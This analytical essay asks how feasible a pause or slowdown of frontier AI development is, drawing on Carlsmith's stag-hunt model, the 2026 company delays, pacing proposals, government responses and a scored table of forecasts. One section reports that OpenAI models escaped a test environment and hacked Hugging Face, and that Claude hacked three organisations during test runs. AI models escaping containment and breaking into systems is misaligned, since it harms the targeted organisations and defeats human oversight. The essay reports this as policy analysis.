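Three months before the letter, Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued against dismissing the idea. She thought people in AI safety had rejected slowing down without examining it, partly because they pictured a perfect worldwide ban. She argued that many smaller steps would also slow AI, and that several of them do not require China's agreement. She also disputed the comparison with an arms race. A country that wins an ordinary arms race is safer than one that loses, but a country that builds an AI it cannot control may destroy itself as well as its rival.

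Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American branch, argued in September 2023 that AI safety researchers had neglected public campaigning because they were unfamiliar with it, and that outside pressure would help colleagues negotiating with companies and officials. If she is right, political will was lacking in 2023 partly because nobody had tried to create it.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) is the most detailed reply to the sceptics. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He says people are "too quick to dismiss" efforts at restraint because they assume politics will stay as it is while AI changes everything else. He is fairly pessimistic himself, but less so about national regulation than about international agreements, because national governments already have the power to make companies comply.

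Much of the case that a joint pause is impossible rests on the idea that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith shows that this need not be true. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country races to superintelligence and its rival does not, 60 per cent if the rival builds it first, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Suppose, using values invented for illustration, that extinction is worth 0 to you, a world your country leads 100, a world the rival leads 40 and a shared world 70. Suppose also that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

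| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| You race | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) ÷ 2 = 33 |

If the rival races, you should race too, since 33 is more than 16. If the rival goes slowly, you should go slowly, since 63 is more than 50. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Let q be the chance that the rival goes slowly. Going slowly is better for you when

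63q + 16(1 − q) > 50q + 33(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 57 per cent. A government that believes its rival will never cooperate will therefore race, and Carlsmith warns that such a belief can be self-fulfilling.

The result depends on how much a slowdown reduces the risk. If the risk when both go slowly were 30 per cent instead of 10, the top left figure would fall to 49, and racing would be better whatever the rival did. The result also depends on what leaders believe. For a president who thinks there is no risk of extinction, the figures would be 70 in the top left, 40 in the top right, 100 in the bottom left and 70 in the bottom right. He would race whatever the rival did, and would see nothing to gain from an agreement. Carlsmith acknowledges this possibility. President Trump, who has called an AI takeover a hoax, holds a position close to it.

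Carlsmith also doubts that a ban would last without some way for governments to approve new systems once they were safe enough, and he thinks plans that lack one are less likely to be adopted. But an international body that judged safety might have to see the companies' secret algorithms, which the United States and China would be reluctant to share.

Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, thinks the campaign for a pause is itself a mistake. His *Press Play To Continue* responds to the moratorium on data centres that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. He expects such proposals to fail and to leave behind "a much worse environment of AI politics", even if their supporters are right about the risks. The first forecast is the usual verdict of infeasibility, but the second can be tested only after a pause has clearly failed, and only with some measure of how hostile politics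 has become.

### Companies that stopped some of their work

When Leicht wrote, nobody had paused much. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI suspended training of one of the models involved, Inc. Russia reports. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic then went through 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and that Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins. It also reports that OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September over safety concerns.

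OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is the closest any leading developer has come to an AI pause. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, covers only the pretraining of one model. Anthropic says no incident prompted it.

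These decisions count against a strong version of the argument from competition, that no leading company would give up time while its rivals carried on. They are also small. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. Suppose that a company at that pace stopped completely for six weeks of the year. Compared with the year before, its progress would be

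2 × 46 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.8 times as great.

The delay would cancel less than a quarter of the increase in speed, and Anthropic did not stop completely.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm even this much. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders also cannot confirm that it keeps its promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

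There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned it on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, and false statements there carry legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic postponed something. According to UA.News, the company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. An auditor could check these transfers more easily than a change to an unpublished schedule. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would still have to take Anthropic's word for most of this, and OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

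Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed a pause. A six-week delay with new products still on sale is also a poor test of how they would react to a long one.

### From stopping to pacing

The 2023 debate was about stopping AI development, but by the autumn of 2026 company leaders were mostly discussing its speed. The AI employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, had gathered 1,178 signatures for international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier AI if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter, now said that the pace might have to come down. He thought the difficulty was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing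 to allow collusion between the biggest laboratories.

In September he added that "pacing" does not mean "stopping", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. He accepted that progress would be slower than it could be, but expected it to remain rapid. Altman also said companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure the public. Each company could do a good deal alone, but an agreement between competitors to restrict output might well be illegal without an exemption.

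Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and asks for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI systems improve their successors. One such limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can work on the next one. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* points out that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, far shorter than Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

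A regulator with power to block a training run until safeguards improve could impose something close to an AI pause on one or more companies. Yet in the same essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. These are reasons to think a pause undesirable, but none shows that it is infeasible. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, so he evidently thinks his own company could stop.

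In a statement the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman had himself criticised the 2023 letter for not explaining where a pause was needed.

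### Governments in the autumn of 2026

Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed one. The reason he gave was that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On 15 September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents.

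Some cooperation followed within two weeks. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent audits. The accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the hotline stops anyone from training a model. But arms control has sometimes begun with a modest step like a hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, weeks before they signed the treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

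Trump's position has since been unclear. On 19 November he told a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The same day he told NBC that he and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, had agreed that at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports. Days earlier his government had ordered data centres in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to obtain American licences before giving local customers access to advanced chips for the benefit of China or other adversaries. So the administration is willing to restrict computing power when the restriction targets a rival.

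The Sanders and Casar bill has passed neither chamber of Congress. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats who will then control both chambers are more open to restrictions, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed an AI law. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) notes that this is O'Reilly's personal expectation. Trump's words in Shenzhen suggest that he would veto such a law.

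Public concern is now easier to see than in 2023. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. About eight in ten thought that keeping AI under human control was an important task for government. Sanders also cites local votes in which 46 of 47 communities chose to halt or limit data centre construction, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Votes are better evidence of commitment than polls, but a community is more likely to hold such a vote if many residents already object. People may also object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills. Neither the poll nor the votes covered halting the training of frontier models.

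### Scoring the verdicts

The table checks each judgement separately. It distinguishes between a delay by one company, a general pause, a national law and a treaty, because a judgement about one may not apply to the others.

| Event | Verdict | Horizon given | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pause | Ng, March 2023: no realistic way to stop every team unless governments step in | None, but the letter asked for six months | No government stepped in, and no general pause took place | Right |
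| General pause | Schmidt, April 2023: it would benefit China | None | No pause to test it on | Cannot be scored |
| General pause | Amodei, November 2026: infeasible | None | Too recent | Open |
| Joint slowdown | Tech Trenches, June 2026: Anthropic will never have to keep its promise to slow down if all its rivals do | Never | Rivals have not all slowed, though Anthropic delayed a model anyway | Open |
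| National law | Leicht, spring 2026: a moratorium will probably fail and will worsen AI politics | None | No moratorium, but more politicians and companies favour limits | Right so far on failure, open on the effects |
| National law | Associated Press, September 2026: "long odds" in a Republican Congress | In effect, January 2027 | Not passed, with a month left | Almost certainly right |
| Law or global cooperation | Garekar, September 2026: unlikely before major incidents | None | No federal safety law, but a hotline with China | Right so far on law, too vague on cooperation |
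| Treaty | Expert quoted by CNA, September 2026: could be harder than Cold War arms treaties | None | No treaty to slow AI | Open |

The sceptics have been right about everything that has clearly been settled. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who predicted that every ambitious proposal would fail would have done as well. The lack of a general pause also doesn't separate careful sceptics from extreme ones. The period from the letter to December 2026 is about 3.7 years. A forecaster who gave a pause a 2 per cent chance each year would have put the probability of no pause over that period at 0.98³·⁷, or 93 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, the probability is 83 per cent, and at 20 per cent a year, it is 44 per cent. The absence of a pause therefore favours the 2 per cent forecast over the 5 per cent forecast by a ratio of only 1.1, and over the 20 per cent forecast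 by 2.1.

The reasons behind the verdicts have a more mixed record than the verdicts themselves. Competition has not prevented individual companies from stopping some of their work, although it probably kept the delays short. The claim that the public had little interest was reasonably accurate in 2023 but no longer is in 2026. Verification remains difficult. Nobody has yet tested the claim that China would exploit an American pause, and the strength of that claim depends on how long the pause would last. Amodei uses it to argue against a pause, but the blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both can be true if the lead is six to twelve months and the precaution takes six weeks.

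Carlsmith's warning against judging by the politics of the day has held up fairly well. He wrote in March 2026 that political will might change dramatically as AI began to affect people's lives, and by September several of the most powerful people in the industry were asking for a slower pace. But he gave no date or probability either, and so far what people say has changed more than what the law requires.

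### Forecasts with numbers, and surveys of experts

None of the verdicts in the table includes a probability. Matthew Barnett is one of the few people to have given one for a closely related event, restrictions lasting more than ten years, but his forecast cannot come true before the 2030s. His range of 10 to 50 per cent is also so wide that forecasters with very different expectations could agree with it.

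Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold have hosted AI policy questions that closed sooner. On Manifold, people bet play money on whether SB 1047 would become law. This California bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so those who bet on "no" won.

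One outcome cannot show whether the market was well calibrated, since a veto is compatible with a price of 10 per cent and with a price of 45 per cent. The veto was also a poor guide to whether California would regulate frontier AI, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law on safety reporting by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Neither bill would have paused AI development, so a good forecasting record on both would be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting a pause.

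Surveys of experts on AI governance have tended to ask what should happen rather than what will. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a list of 50 possible safety measures to 92 specialists from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50, including one under which laboratories would pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for a conditional pause by a single company, but not a forecast that any company would carry one out. The 41 people who did not reply may also have been less enthusiastic.

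In late 2023, Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, roughly a third of respondents preferred slower progress and slightly more preferred faster. A politician could have quoted either survey as evidence of whether "the experts" supported a slowdown. The first sampled people who work on governance and safety, and the second sampled people who build AI systems.

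Neither survey measures feasibility, because researchers can support or oppose a pause whatever they think its chances are. A survey that asked about both support and likelihood would also show how closely the two are related. If nearly everyone who opposed a pause also thought it impossible, that would suggest their wishes were influencing their forecasts, as happened among the political scientists in Little's study who had the most negative views of American democracy.

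### Developers as judges of limits on themselves

The people most often quoted on whether a pause is feasible run the companies that would have to pause. They are the best judges of what their own companies can do. When Amodei says that Anthropic could delay pretraining by six weeks, he is reporting something he controls, and nobody outside the company is better placed to know. He has no such advantage in predicting how Congress will vote or whether Xi would accept inspectors.

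He also has a great deal at stake, because a long general pause would threaten the growth that Anthropic's new shareholders are paying for. The company raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Tech Trenches argues that moderate rules, such as evaluators and waiting periods, impose costs that a rich company can easily bear but a smaller rival cannot. If so, a leading developer has a motive to call a pause infeasible and moderate regulation realistic, whether or not those judgements are correct.

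The company's private lobbying gives some support to this suspicion. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for regulators to block unsafe models and for states to stay free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, and the company had said within days of the leak that it would revise the part on state laws. Still, anyone using a developer's public statements to judge what is politically possible should also look at the bills it supports.

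Tech Trenches gives too much weight to timing. It lists warnings from Anthropic that came close to a product launch or a financial announcement, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Between September and November alone, Anthropic released new models twice, filed its prospectus and listed its shares. Almost any essay published in those months would have appeared within a few weeks of one of these events.

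Employees of AI companies are another source of expert opinion, and they sometimes disagree with their employers. The Associated Press reported that a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban what their companies are trying to build. Carlsmith defends efforts at restraint that the head of his company calls infeasible. Such employees know the technology and often hold shares in their companies, so their support for limits goes against their financial interest. This makes them more credible about the dangers, but not necessarily good judges of how the Senate would vote.

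The Associated Press reporter who wrote of "long odds" may know little about training runs, but anyone who covers Congress knows how many bills die in committee, which is more useful for judging whether a national law will pass. Diplomats who have negotiated inspections would be better than reporters or engineers at judging whether a treaty is feasible, though few of them have worked on anything that changes as fast as AI.

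Trump's opinion is different again, because he can veto a law and decide whether to negotiate a treaty. When he says that he won't allow robust regulation, he is mainly announcing what he intends to do. His statement is therefore excellent evidence that he won't sign a pause while he is in office, which under the Constitution is until January 2029 at the latest, but much weaker evidence about what his successor will do.
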